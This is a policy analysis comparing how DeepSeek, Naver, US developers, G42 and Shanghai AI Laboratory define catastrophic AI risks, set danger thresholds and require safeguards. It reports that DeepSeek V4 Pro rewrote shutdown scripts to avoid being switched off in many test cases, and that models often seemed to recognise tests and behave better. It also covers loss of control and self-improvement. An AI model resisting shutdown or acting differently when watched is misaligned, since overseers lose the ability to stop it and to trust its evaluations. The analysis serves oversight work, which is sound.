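Concordia AI's results show that the distinction between ability and tendency matters in practice. DeepSeek V4 Pro was worse at covert manipulation than its predecessor, in that its attempts were easier to spot. It was also much more inclined to avoid persuading people on harmful topics, but it still avoided it clearly less often than the other models compared. A single manipulation score would have hidden the fact that only the ability result looked reassuring.

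It is risky to rely too heavily on a good result on a test of a model's tendencies, because the model may recognise the test and behave better than it otherwise would. Concordia AI saw frequent signs of this on some standard benchmarks and advises caution with those results.

The other reason is specific to open weights. Anyone who downloads a model can retrain it, and Tse and colleagues cite research in which even harmless, commonly used training data weakened a model's safety behaviour. A model's tendencies at release therefore predict the behaviour of downloaded copies much less reliably than that of the version on DeepSeek's own servers. This makes the distinction least useful for open-weight releases, on which DeepSeek's policy places its strictest conditions.

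### What "loss of control" refers to

Developers use "loss of control" for an outcome, an ability or a tendency.

DeepSeek's basic definition, like Naver's in 2024, describes an outcome in which people have lost the ability to control a model. Developers can't test for that outcome before it happens, so they have to choose some ability or tendency as a warning sign.

Long-range autonomy, one of OpenAI's research categories, is an ability. So are self-replication and self-improvement, which DeepSeek includes under loss of control, according to ChinaTechNews. That detail needs checking against DeepSeek's own text, because ChinaTechNews is a minor site and wrongly places the company in Beijing. Google DeepMind's exploratory work on misalignment and xAI's concern with deceptive models relate more to a model's tendencies.

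Judging a model by its tendencies instead of its abilities can reverse the verdict. Concordia AI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro had limited ability to replicate itself, improve itself or act covertly over long periods. By that measure, it poses little risk of loss of control. But it rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being switched off in 40 percent of the relevant cases without external guardrails and 12 percent with them, which is a reason for concern about its tendencies. The shutdown results should be read with caution, because the test was one of those in which the model often seemed to know it was being tested.

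The open-weight template that Concordia AI wrote with Z.ai leaves out loss of control. Tse and colleagues say there is no substantial evidence that open release makes this risk worse, and they promise to add it if such evidence appears. But in Concordia AI's own tests, the model resisted shutdown more than three times as often without the guardrails, which are not included with downloaded weights.

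One benchmark is weak evidence about the world. A simpler objection is that no developer can switch off copies that run on other people's computers, so if loss of control includes being unable to shut a model down, open release necessarily makes that part of the problem worse. DeepSeek seems to give this more weight than the template does. It tests every model it intends to release openly in all four risk areas, including loss of control, and runs those tests without service-level guardrails.

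TC260 used "loss of control" in another sense in its warning about weapons knowledge. The Carnegie Endowment translates the phrase there as "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities". The concern is that terrorists could obtain dangerous knowledge, which company frameworks would classify as misuse.

### Automation of AI research

Three developers in the tables treat the automation of AI research as a separate risk. Anthropic named it in version 2.2 of its framework as one of its two most pressing catastrophic risks, alongside chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI tracks it as "AI Self-improvement", and Google DeepMind has a category for machine learning research and development. The worry is that a model able to do researchers' work could help create more capable models faster than people can test them or prepare safeguards.

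None of the non-Western companies gives it a separate category. Several explanations are possible, and they fit the evidence unequally well.

At least some Chinese developers clearly know about the risk of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their own successors, and take it seriously. Shanghai AI Laboratory's researchers test for "uncontrolled AI R&D" as a separate area in their February 2026 report. AI Safety in China, a newsletter on the field, lists recursive self-improvement among the topics of a 2026 safety forum in Shanghai. Yicai's news story about DeepSeek's policy also mentions a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for a speed limit on the process.

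Another possible explanation, that non-Western models are too far behind to pose a self-improvement risk, has only partial support. Concordia AI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro had little ability to improve itself. But the model trailed the best closed and open-weight models in every area tested, and DeepSeek still put those areas on its list. The division is also not simply between the US and everyone else, because the American companies Meta and xAI had no separate category for self-improvement in November 2025 either.

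The way developers choose which risks to cover is a better explanation. Meta starts from a catastrophic outcome and works backwards to the scenarios that could produce it. The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also recommends mapping the paths from a model to a severe outcome and looking at where the model would help an adversary. Automated research is hard to fit into this approach because it is a step towards many different outcomes and may involve no adversary. But the approach doesn't rule it out, since OpenAI tracks self-improvement and requires a causal path to severe harm for every category it tracks.

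DeepSeek most likely covers automated AI research under another heading. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek's loss-of-control category includes self-improvement. Concordia AI also tested self-improvement under loss of control, and the EU's list has no separate entry for it. Naver's current framework is based on services, so a category for automated AI research would have little to apply to. This doesn't explain why the category was missing in 2024, when Naver was still writing about frontier models.

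How a developer categorizes the risk from automated research can affect whether a model triggers safeguards. A model could do the work of a thousand researchers and still follow every instruction. People could steer it, correct it and switch it off, so it wouldn't meet DeepSeek's basic definition of loss of control. Under OpenAI's or Google DeepMind's approach, the same model could still trigger safeguards because of what it can do. This is a fairly strong reason for a separate category, although developers who adopt one have to decide where useful help with programming ends and dangerous automation begins.

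### Narrow lists and wide lists

DeepSeek's list is deliberately short because the policy concerns systemic risks from "high-impact dual-use capabilities", a literal translation of the wording reported by the technology site IT之家. US developers similarly limit the risks they cover. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Version 1.1 of Meta's framework required a risk to be plausible, catastrophic, "net new" and irreparable. Harms such as discrimination in a hiring tool would fail most of these tests.

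Naver took the opposite approach in version 2.0. Its grid of nine kinds of risk combines three groups it wants to protect (users, members of society and the "AI service ecosystem") with three values (life and physical safety, economic value and freedom from unjust discrimination). Naver gives no examples in the grid, and the nine kinds are less distinct than they look. One is risk to the life and physical safety of the AI service ecosystem, although Naver's explanation of that value mentions only users and the public.

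The English text does not mention weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control or automated AI research. The grid would still cover a biological attack, because it would threaten the life and physical safety of members of society. But that category could include almost anything, so it gives staff little reason to test for any particular danger.

The main argument against wide lists is that staff time and management attention are limited, and common, visible problems tend to crowd out rare ones. Naver's procedure lends this argument some support. Its assessment matrix specifies an impact assessment before launch only for high-impact services in its legally defined "special domain". A general chatbot that could help someone make a pathogen would presumably fall outside that domain. Naver would then have to prepare "safety measures suited to the service context", which is also what it requires for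 far milder problems.

The argument for wide lists is that they include the harms people are likely to meet. Naver runs services for tens of millions of users, and a shopping agent is far more likely to lose someone's money than to help cause a pandemic. US developers that leave such harms out of their frameworks can still address them in usage policies and other documents, and in China, state rules on content cover some of them. But a reader of the framework alone can't tell how well the other documents cover these harms, or whether anyone senior is responsible for them.

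Small harms can also add up to a large one. Tse and colleagues point out that when many applications depend on a few open models, a flaw in one model can cause failures in all those applications at once. A list organised around single catastrophic events could easily miss this kind of harm. Wide lists also appear outside South Korea. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that a minority of frameworks also cover risks such as unlawful discrimination at scale and child sexual exploitation.

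Part of the disagreement comes from comparing documents that sort risks differently. Qiao and colleagues observe that the EU AI Act classifies applications by their level of risk, while some frontier developers classify risks by what a model can do. Naver's new framework is closer to the EU AI Act. It is a reasonable way to manage a search engine or a shopping agent, but a poor substitute for a frontier framework, which Naver still needs because it develops models as well as using other companies'.

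Any fixed list of risks can also miss a danger that nobody has thought of yet. The Future of Life Institute found that Google DeepMind had promised to keep looking for new risk areas and that Meta used expert workshops to find them. Anthropic's version 2.2 and xAI's framework specified no such process. Naver adds newly identified risks to its taxonomy and expects AI agents that act on a user's behalf to create risks that it will have to define.

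On balance, the problem with Naver's list is that it leaves out specific catastrophic risks, not that it includes too much. The Shanghai template covers accidents and systemic risks as well as misuse and loss of control, yet it still sets specific red lines for cyberattacks, biological threats, manipulation and loss of control. Naver could likewise name a few catastrophic risks within its grid and treat them more strictly, while keeping all the everyday harms.

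## How each framework decides that a model is dangerous

After listing a risk, a developer needs a rule for deciding when a model poses too much of it. The frameworks contain four kinds of rule. Most US developers and G42 describe a dangerous ability in words and ask whether the model has it. DeepSeek compares the model with other developers' models. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI recommend a warning line and a red line for each risk. Naver judges the service instead of the model. The same model can pass under one rule and fail under another. Under DeepSeek's rule, a competitor's actions can also change the result.

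### Describing a dangerous ability

OpenAI's "High" threshold for cyberattacks is typical. A model reaches this threshold if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", either by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that attackers could use in practice. It reaches the "Critical" threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

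Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. A model reaches the cyberattack level if it helps enough with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". A model reaches Anthropic's threshold for chemical and biological weapons if it could "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make and use them. G42's summary has only the phrase "enabling automated cyberattacks" and doesn't specify how large the attack or how well defended the target has to be.

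To apply thresholds like these, staff start from a threat model, which is an account of how someone could cause the harm and what currently stops them. They then describe a model that would remove that obstacle. They can't let the model help with a real attack, so they choose tests that stand in for one, such as hacking exercises on a simulated network. Finally, someone has to decide whether the results mean the model fits that description.

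It is often hard to decide whether a model has reached a danger threshold. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the relevant threshold, although it had not established that it had. OpenAI did much the same two months later with ChatGPT agent and its own biological threshold. A less cautious developer could have concluded from similar results that its model was below the threshold and still claimed to follow its framework.

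Words such as "help" and "additional" also need a baseline. OpenAI uses a 2021 baseline for biological threats, so its threshold stays the same as better models become public. If a developer instead compares each model with what is available at the time, the threshold rises over time. Google DeepMind's phrase could refer to either a fixed or a changing baseline.

### DeepSeek's three tiers

After testing a model in its four risk areas, DeepSeek compares it with two groups of reference models, which the Beijing News reporter 赵 (2026) identifies in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*. The open-weight reference set contains the strongest models that anyone can download. The frontier reference set contains the leading models that their developers offer only through controlled access, such as an API. The comparison puts the model in one of three tiers, which 程 (2026) describes in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*,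 an article for the technology site Zhidongxi:

| Tier | Position in the risk area | Further analysis before open release |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard assessment only |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier reference | Red-line analysis |
| L3 | Equal to or above the frontier reference | Red-line analysis that must show a safety margin |

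DeepSeek assigns a separate tier for each area because a model with mediocre average scores could still be the most dangerous one available in a single area. A model can therefore be L1 for manipulation and L3 for cyberattacks. According to ChinaTechNews, an L3 rating in any one area triggers the strictest condition on releasing the weights.

The red-line analysis is meant to show how close a model comes to an unacceptable outcome, which the comparison with its competitors does not show. *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), from the Shanghai news site 观察者网 (Guancha), reports that DeepSeek bases this analysis on version 2.0 of the template by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI. The analysis covers five red lines across the four risk areas.

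DeepSeek also estimates how severe and how likely each harm is, how uncertain the estimate is, and what the release contributes to the risk. 程 lists "marginal" and "cumulative" contributions separately. Presumably, the marginal contribution is the risk one release adds beyond that of the models already available, and the cumulative contribution is the total risk a series of releases adds.

The Chinese accounts differ on what DeepSeek compares. 观察者网 describes L1 in terms of benchmark performance, Yicai's Chinese report in terms of capability, and 程 in terms of risk. These criteria could place the same model in different tiers. For example, a model with modest skills and a strong tendency to deceive might score low on capability but high on risk.

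DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed the best open-weight models so far in Concordia AI's tests that its capabilities would probably have put it in L1, the lowest tier, throughout. If the tiers depend on capability alone, its resistance to shutdown would not have raised its tier, and only the standard assessment could have stopped its release.

The tiers may also change soon. On 4 December, 观察者网 noticed that DeepSeek had taken the file off its website a day after publishing it, though users' saved copies continued to circulate. 观察者网 seems to be the only outlet that reported the removal, and it gave no reason. DeepSeek could be correcting a detail or reconsidering the policy.

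### Yellow lines and red lines

Shanghai AI Laboratory's researchers define red lines as "intolerable thresholds" and yellow lines as "early warning indicators". A model below the yellow line is in a green zone, where routine deployment and monitoring are enough. If a model is between the two lines, the developer should strengthen safeguards and control deployment. If it crosses the red line, the developer should suspend development, deployment or both.

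A developer can base a yellow line on a test result, such as a success rate on hacking tasks, but a red line also needs a threat scenario. Version 2.0 of the template divides this scenario into the deployment environment, the source of the threat and the enabling capability. For a cyberattack, these might be a model with access to the internet, a criminal group that wants to use it, and the skill to break into a power company's network. A high test score provides evidence about the skill but little about the other two.

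When the laboratory's researchers tested a range of frontier models against the red and yellow lines in July 2025, they found that none crossed a red line. Most crossed the yellow line for persuasion, but none crossed the one for cyberattacks. For biological and chemical risks, the researchers couldn't rule out that most models were in the yellow zone. When a result is inconclusive like this, the developer still has to decide which zone's rules to follow.

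Google DeepMind similarly sets "alert thresholds" on its tests, designed to trigger before a model reaches a Critical Capability Level. The main advantage of both approaches is that they give developers more time. A developer with a single threshold may learn that a model is dangerous only after training it, when commercial pressure to release it is highest.

### Naver's matrix of use and impact

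Naver assesses a service by its purpose, how widely people will use it and how much it could affect them. Staff first check whether the service falls in the legally defined "special domain". If it does, they classify it as a "High AI Service Risk" when the expected impact on people is high and a "Notable" one when it is low.

Naver places all other services in the general domain and divides them by scope of use. It rates a broad service that people can use for many purposes as a "Notable" risk, and a narrow, low-impact service as a "Low" risk. Naver can deal with a low-risk service's problems mainly after launch.

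Naver's framework is less clear about narrow services with a high expected impact. Its explanation also treats general services with a high expected impact as Notable, which would include narrow ones, but its grid seems to put narrow services under Low. Naver doesn't say how many users or purposes make a service broad, or how much harm counts as a high impact, so two teams could easily classify the same product differently.

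Naver's 2024 framework tied its tests to the model, with a review every three months or after a sixfold rise in capability. The matrix in version 2.0 contains no measure of capability, and no general service can reach the High level, whatever its model can do.

### One model under all four designs

Suppose an unreleased model scores 70 out of 100 on a cyber test, the best open-weight model scores 65, and the best closed model scores 85. Under DeepSeek's rule, the new model is L2 for cyberattacks because it beats the best open-weight model but not the best closed one.

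A week later, a rival releases an open-weight model that scores 72. The developer's unchanged model still scores 70 but is now rated L1. If it is also rated L1 in the other three areas, the developer no longer needs a red-line analysis to release its weights.

Applying the other designs to this model requires more information than its score of 70. Suppose testers also find that it can break into poorly defended networks on its own by using known flaws, but that it fails against well-defended ones and discovers no new flaws. Suppose too that the yellow line on this test is at 60, and that the model does not cross the red line in any realistic scenario.

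| Design | Before the rival's release | After it | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | L2 | L1 | The open reference rose from 65 to 72 |
| OpenAI | Probably below High | No change | The model fails against well-defended targets |
| G42 | Possibly over the threshold | No change | Attacks on weak networks are still automated cyberattacks |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | Yellow zone | No change | 70 is above the line at 60 |
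| Naver, as a public coding assistant | Notable | No change | General domain, broad scope |
| Naver, as a tool for sorting a small team's files | Low | No change | General domain, narrow scope, low impact |

OpenAI and G42 use the same type of threshold but could still reach different verdicts, so a threshold's wording can matter as much as its type. Naver gives each model two ratings. That is reasonable for a company managing products, but neither rating would help Naver decide whether to publish a model's weights, because it can't know what services other people will build with them.

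Google DeepMind's framework is harder to classify. If it measures "additional" harm against everything already public, the rival's release could lower its estimate of that harm too. Describing a dangerous capability protects against this only if the developer also fixes the baseline, as OpenAI does by comparing against the tools available in 2021.

### Does an equal model add risk?

The argument for relative tiers is that a release matters only for the difference it makes. If a criminal can already download a rival's model that scores 72, releasing a second model that scores 70 adds little to what the criminal can do. Withholding the second model would deprive researchers, businesses and defenders of a useful tool for almost no gain in safety. The argument is particularly strong for open weights, because nobody can recall the rival's model once people have copied it.

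The argument depends on the two models being close substitutes, and a benchmark score is limited evidence of that. The model that scored 70 might run on a cheaper computer, work better in some languages or be easier to retrain for attacks. The two models might also succeed at different tasks, so an attacker could do more with both than with either alone. And a gap of two points could easily be noise. These objections don't defeat the argument, but they suggest that L1 should require a clear gap below the open reference rather than any gap.

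The upper boundary is harder to defend. Suppose, again with invented scores, that a model scores 86 when the best closed model scores 85. That makes it L3, so DeepSeek may not release its weights without a safety margin. If a US company then launches a closed model that scores 95, the first model drops to L2.

The argument about substitutes mostly fails here, because the company that runs the closed model can monitor its users, refuse dangerous requests and close accounts. None of this is possible with downloaded weights, so a criminal gains much less from the closed model's launch than from an open release at 86. The launch of a stronger closed model therefore doesn't make a weaker open one safe. One could still defend the frontier reference as only marking where developers have little experience of what models do, but that is an argument about how well people understand the risk.

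### How the tiers drift

The main objection to relative tiers is that they rise as the field's models improve. Suppose several developers take turns releasing open-weight models, each scoring five points more than the last. After six releases, the best open model has gone from 65 to 95, yet each developer could say that its own release made little difference. Those 30 points could separate a model that helps a student with security exercises from one that can attack a hospital.

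DeepSeek's L1 releases can't cause this drift, at least on the scores DeepSeek measures. An L1 model is by definition weaker than the strongest open model in each area, so releasing it doesn't raise the open reference. Only an L2 or L3 release does, and DeepSeek requires a red-line analysis for both. The claim that each release justifies the next therefore holds only for releases that set a new record.

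However, any developer can raise the open reference, even one with no safety framework. DeepSeek could then release a model at L1 that it would have had to analyse a month earlier.

The open reference also cannot fall when developers release weaker models, because the stronger weights that people have already downloaded remain available. 观察者网 notes that Alibaba and Tencent have recently announced measures to reduce the cyberattack abilities of their advanced models. These measures could keep the open reference from rising and leave more of DeepSeek's future models in L2.

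### What the red-line analysis can prevent

DeepSeek's red-line analysis is the natural protection against upward drift, because a red line doesn't rise when a competitor releases a better model. DeepSeek took its red lines from a template by two other organisations, so relaxing them quietly would be harder than relaxing lines of its own. However, those organisations can revise the red lines, and DeepSeek could stop using the template.

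The protection is strongest at L3. Whatever its competitors have done, DeepSeek will not release the weights unless the analysis documents a margin between the residual risk and the red line.

The safeguard is weaker at L2. DeepSeek has to carry out the analysis and meet several other conditions, including approval by its ethics committee. However, none of the published accounts mentions a safety margin at this tier. The committee would presumably refuse a model that had crossed a red line, but it is less clear what it would do with a model just short of one. Because an L2 release can raise the open reference, a margin would slow the drift most at this tier.

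The most serious gap is that there is no red-line analysis at L1. Suppose the red line for cyberattacks corresponds to a score of 80, and a careless rival releases an open model that scores 90. A DeepSeek model that scores 85 would then be L1, so DeepSeek could release it without checking whether it crosses the red line.

DeepSeek has two other ways to catch this. It has said it won't proceed with a release if it judges the residual risk unacceptable, and it estimates the model's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal one. If staff give weight to the cumulative estimate, they could refuse a release that looks harmless next to the latest rival model. But 程 reports no level at which the cumulative contribution becomes too high, so the effect of this estimate depends on the people making it.

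Refusing to release the model would probably have little immediate effect on attackers, because the model that scored 90 is already public. The analysis would still be useful, since governments and other developers would need to know if public models had crossed a red line. DeepSeek could fix most of this problem by running the analysis for every open release, or by comparing new models with the open models available on a fixed date, as OpenAI did for its biological baseline.

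### US clauses that depend on competitors

Several US developers accept the same argument about marginal risk, though they usually apply it to safeguards. OpenAI says it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent protections, because Anthropic's own addition to the risk would then be small. Version 3.0 separates the measures Anthropic will take alone from those it recommends for the whole industry.

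These clauses have the same weakness, since one careless developer can give all the others a reason to do less. They differ from DeepSeek's tiers in how much a company must do before it benefits. OpenAI promises to confirm that the risk landscape has changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly and to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The model also remains rated "High". Under DeepSeek's rule, the rating falls, and the company needn't announce or justify the change. DeepSeek does promise to state its reasons for each release in the model card, which could reveal the tier if DeepSeek chooses to include it.

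Meta's framework came closest to DeepSeek's design. In version 1.1, the top threshold applied to a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. This threshold was relative in effect, because Meta's model would not have met it if a rival's open model enabled the same scenario. Meta was developing open-weight models when it wrote the framework, which may explain the resemblance.

The EU's Code of Practice also compares models with public ones, so the idea isn't unique to China. Developers are exempt from the Code's commitment on protecting weights from theft if their model is less capable than one that anyone can download. This seems sensible, since a thief would have little reason to steal the weaker model. The comparison works best when the only question is what an attacker would gain.

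### How measurable the thresholds are

A threshold is measurable if two competent teams assessing the same model would probably agree on whether it crosses the threshold. That depends on whether the developer names its tests, on where its threat models come from, and on how it allows for error.

| Framework | Tests | Threat models | Safety margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Chosen by staff for each risk | Its own | Judged case by case |
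| Google DeepMind | Early-warning tests | Its own | Alerts set before the critical level |
| xAI | Named benchmark and pass rates | Its own | None beyond the pass rate |
| DeepSeek | Comparison with reference models | Shanghai template | "Sufficient" at L3, recorded internally |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | Benchmarks in the laboratory's technical reports | Their own | Gap between yellow and red lines |
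| Naver | Safety evaluation of the service | None; uses a legal definition and its own risk grid | None |

Of the companies, xAI gives the most exact numbers. Under its August 2025 framework, xAI accepts a model for deployment if the model lies in fewer than half of the cases on MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to be dishonest. The threshold is precise enough that two teams could agree on whether a model passes, but it is very lenient, since a model that lied 49 percent of the time would pass.

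DeepSeek's tiers look almost as precise, because test scores are easy to compare. But the precision depends on which tests DeepSeek chooses and how hard its staff try to draw out each model's full ability. The tier will be too low if they underestimate their own model and too high if they underestimate the reference models, which is the safer mistake. Closed reference models could often be underestimated, since their developers' safeguards may block the test. Benchmarks also distinguish models less well as scores near the maximum. Once the best open model scores 98 and the frontier model 99, only one point separates L1 from L3.

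The red-line analysis involves even more judgement. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits, and doesn't commit to publishing its full analyses of safety margins for top-tier models. 程 regards quantifying the margin as an open problem for the whole industry, which is fair, since no US developer in the table gives a numerical margin for severe harm either. But outsiders can compare OpenAI's published test results with its published description of a "High" model. With DeepSeek, they may be able to reproduce the comparison that sets the tier, but not the margin that decides whether an L3 model's weights become public.

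## What safeguards each framework requires

In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR found safeguards for deployed models and for model weights in nearly every framework it compared, so the frameworks differ mainly in how specific their commitments are. "We will apply appropriate protections" and "we will filter answers about pathogens before release" both count as safeguards, but only the second is specific enough for outsiders to tell if a developer has broken it.

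### Four questions about a safeguard

A specific clause answers four questions:

- Measure: what will the developer do or install?
- Trigger: which finding about a model makes the measure compulsory?
- Time: by when must the measure be in place?
- Check: how can anyone tell that it is in place and works?

An invented clause that answers all four might read: "Before we release a model that reaches the biological threshold, we will filter its answers, and an outside team must fail to get past the filter in 100 hours of trying."

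The table applies the questions to one deployment clause and one security clause from each of six companies. Deployment safeguards limit misuse of a deployed model, and security safeguards protect its weights from theft. The three US companies are those with the most developed safeguard standards. "No" means that the clause doesn't answer the question, though a longer internal text may.

| Framework | Clause | Measure | Trigger | Time | Check |
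|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2.2) | Deployment standard, level 3 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Anthropic (2.2) | Security standard, level 3 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| OpenAI (2) | Safeguards for a "High" model | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| OpenAI (2) | Security controls for a "High" model | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Google DeepMind (3.0) | Mitigations at a Critical Capability Level | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
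| Google DeepMind (3.0) | Recommended security level | Partly | Yes | No | Partly |
| G42 (summary) | Deployment level 2 | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| G42 (summary) | Security level 3 | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| DeepSeek (summary) | Open release at L2 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| DeepSeek (summary) | Protection of weights | No | All models | No | No |
| Naver (2.0) | Measures for a "Notable" service | No | Partly | Partly | No |
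| Naver (2.0) | Protection of weights | Not found | – | – | – |

The US companies do best on triggers. Their deployment clauses are weaker on measures because they mostly require a result, such as making misuse hard enough, and list controls that staff may use to achieve it. G42 lists controls for each level but doesn't specify what they have to achieve.

Neither approach is clearly better. An outsider can easily check whether a company has a prompt filter, but even a bad filter would satisfy G42's wording. It would not satisfy OpenAI's, but OpenAI's own staff and leadership decide whether the filter is bad. A strong clause would name both a control and the result it must achieve.

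Naver's deployment clause is the least specific. Its "safety measures suited to the service context" could mean a warning label or a complete redesign. Naver does not define a broad service, so the trigger is only partly clear, and the timing mostly has to be inferred from its rule that low-risk services can wait until after launch.

A clause can be specific and still lenient. For example, xAI's rule would score well on all four questions, even though it lets a model lie in up to half of test cases.

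### G42's two ladders

G42 arranges its safeguards on two ladders of four levels each, one for deployment and one for security:

| Level | Deployment | Security |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic safeguards for minimal risks | No significant security risk; possible open-source release |
| 2 | Real-time monitoring, prompt filtering, detection of unusual behaviour | Access controls, red-teaming, simulated attacks |
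| 3 | Red-teaming, phased rollouts, adversarial testing | Encryption, multi-party access controls, zero-trust architecture |
| 4 | "Maximum safety protocols" | "Maximum security measures" |

Only the middle levels contain controls concrete enough for a security engineer to build and an auditor to check for. At security level 3, for example, multi-party access prevents any employee from reaching the weights alone, and a zero-trust system checks every request, even those from inside the company's network.

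For the top and bottom levels, G42's summary mostly describes how strong the safeguards should be, without specifying what they are. The vagueness of "basic" matters little at level 1, which is for models with minimal risks. "Maximum" is a bigger problem at level 4, which would apply to the models that most need a precise rule. Two G42 engineers could read the summary and disagree completely about what level 4 requires. The full document may well be more specific.

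G42's deployment level 3 introduces no new barriers. G42 uses red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses, and adversarial testing to check whether its barriers hold, and a phased rollout to limit how many people can exploit a mistake. If the levels are cumulative, as seems likely, a level 3 model has the same monitoring and filters as a level 2 model, but G42 has better evidence of whether they work.

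It makes sense for G42 to set separate levels for deployment safeguards and security, because a model that only its own staff use needs no filter against malicious customers, but its weights would be just as useful to a thief. G42 also assigns models that might be released openly to the lowest security level, which fits the principle that a developer should publish weights only if it would not be concerned about their theft.

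The summary doesn't link the thresholds to the safeguard levels. G42 writes that deployment safeguards escalate with a model's "risk profile", but doesn't specify which level applies to a model that can help with biological weapons. Someone has to decide that for each model, which is why the table marks G42 only "partly" for its triggers.

G42's timing also depends on the company rather than the model. The first two phases of its rollout, which include basic security protocols, red-teaming and monitoring, should have ended by February 2026, a year after publication. During that first year, G42 was still building the safeguards for its middle levels. It deserves some credit for admitting this, since few developers publish a timetable.

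### Where the US standards are vague

Anthropic sorts its safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels. In version 2.2 of its framework, the level 3 deployment standard requires Anthropic to make its safeguards robust against persistent attempts at misuse, and to support that claim with threat modelling, red-teaming, monitoring and quick repair of weaknesses. The level 3 security standard requires protection against attackers such as criminal groups and corporate spies, but not against the most capable state hackers. Naming the attackers is more useful than promising "strong" security, because auditors then know which attacks to simulate.

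The deployment result is the vague part. "Persistent" attempts could last an afternoon or a year, and no safeguard stops every attempt. Version 3.0 also contains recommendations for the whole industry, so an analyst has to check that a safeguard is not one of these before counting it as a commitment.

OpenAI's framework gives examples of safeguards for a "High" model, such as monitoring use and giving trusted customers wider access. Staff may choose others, and must document why whichever set they choose is enough. The safeguards must "sufficiently" reduce the risk, but OpenAI sets no numerical threshold for this. It lists more specific practices for security, including restricted access and layered defences.

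Google DeepMind bases its security recommendations on a scale from RAND, a US research organisation, with five levels defined by the attackers each should stop. Level 2 should stop professional hackers looking for easy targets, level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders, and level 4 should stop the ordinary operations of leading state agencies. Google DeepMind recommends roughly level 2 for models that reach its biological or cyberattack thresholds, level 3 for those that reach its threshold for accelerating AI research, and level 4 for those that reach its threshold for automating it.

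RAND's scale makes it easier to compare companies than G42's "maximum" does, because RAND publishes what it expects at each level. But Google DeepMind promises only general alignment with the scale, and it presents the levels as recommendations whose value depends on other developers adopting them. Its ranking is also debatable, because it recommends weaker protection for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon than for one that could speed up AI research. Google DeepMind may assume that states would try harder to steal the model that speeds up research, which is plausible, but a terrorist group would want the one that helps build weapons.

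The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), an outside review, found the same weaknesses across the industry, with companies still lacking measurable thresholds and "clearly defined mitigation triggers". US triggers look better in the table here because it records only whether a clause has one. The cases of Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent suggest that two teams could still disagree about whether a model had reached a trigger.

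### DeepSeek's two channels

DeepSeek assesses each model separately as a hosted service, which people reach through its website or API, and as an open-weight release. According to Yicai's Chinese report, it does this because it loses much of its control over how a model is used once the weights are public, and the guardrails on its servers are not included in the release.

Separating the hosted service from open release matters because DeepSeek tests the safeguards as well as the model, and the available safeguards differ between the two. For example, if a model can explain how to make a pathogen more infectious, a filter on DeepSeek's servers might block nearly all such answers. Someone who downloads the weights can run the model without that filter, so the same model could pass for the hosted service but fail for open release.

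DeepSeek addresses this difference by testing without service-side guardrails. 赵 gives the Chinese term for these tests as 无护栏评测 ("guardrail-free evaluation") and says they are meant to approximate what outsiders will have once they hold the weights.

*DeepSeek無護欄 4成改寫關機腳本* (范, 2026) reports that in Concordia AI's tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro, attacks that adapted to the model's defences cut its safety scores by about 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails restored 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. Testing only the hosted service would have made the downloadable model look much safer than it is.

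A test without guardrails still misses the worst case, because it measures the model as DeepSeek releases it, while a determined attacker would retrain it first. Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in 2025, OpenAI trained versions of the larger one for biology and hacking to see how dangerous an altered copy could become. None of the accounts of DeepSeek's policy mentions a similar test. Such a test would be the most useful addition DeepSeek could make, at least for models in the upper two tiers.

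### What each tier requires

An L1 model needs only the standard assessment before release. At L2, 程 reports, DeepSeek must meet these conditions besides carrying out the red-line analysis:

- apply the safeguards in its policy strictly, giving priority to those that still work after release;
- for an open-weight release, complete the guardrail-free evaluation and consider releasing in stages;
- obtain explicit approval from its ethics committee.

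The preference for lasting safeguards is the best idea in the list, because it discourages staff from relying on filters that would protect only the hosted version. The word "consider" is the weakest part, because DeepSeek could briefly consider a staged release, reject it and still comply.

The accounts also differ on when the guardrail-free evaluation applies. 程 lists it as a condition for L2, while Yicai and 观察者网 report that every model meant for open release undergoes it. The broader version makes more sense, since staff can't know that an open release belongs in L1 until they have tested the version users will download.

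At L3, the required safety margin applies only to publishing the weights. Based on published accounts, DeepSeek could still offer an L3 model through its API if it judged the remaining risk of doing so acceptable, much as US companies do with their strongest models.

DeepSeek promises to protect its models and infrastructure against unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft of the parameters, but 程 reports no specific controls and no stronger protection for higher tiers. Security matters most for a model that DeepSeek considers too dangerous to publish, because its theft would do the most damage. G42 and the US companies all strengthen security as the danger grows, and DeepSeek should do the same for any model it withholds.

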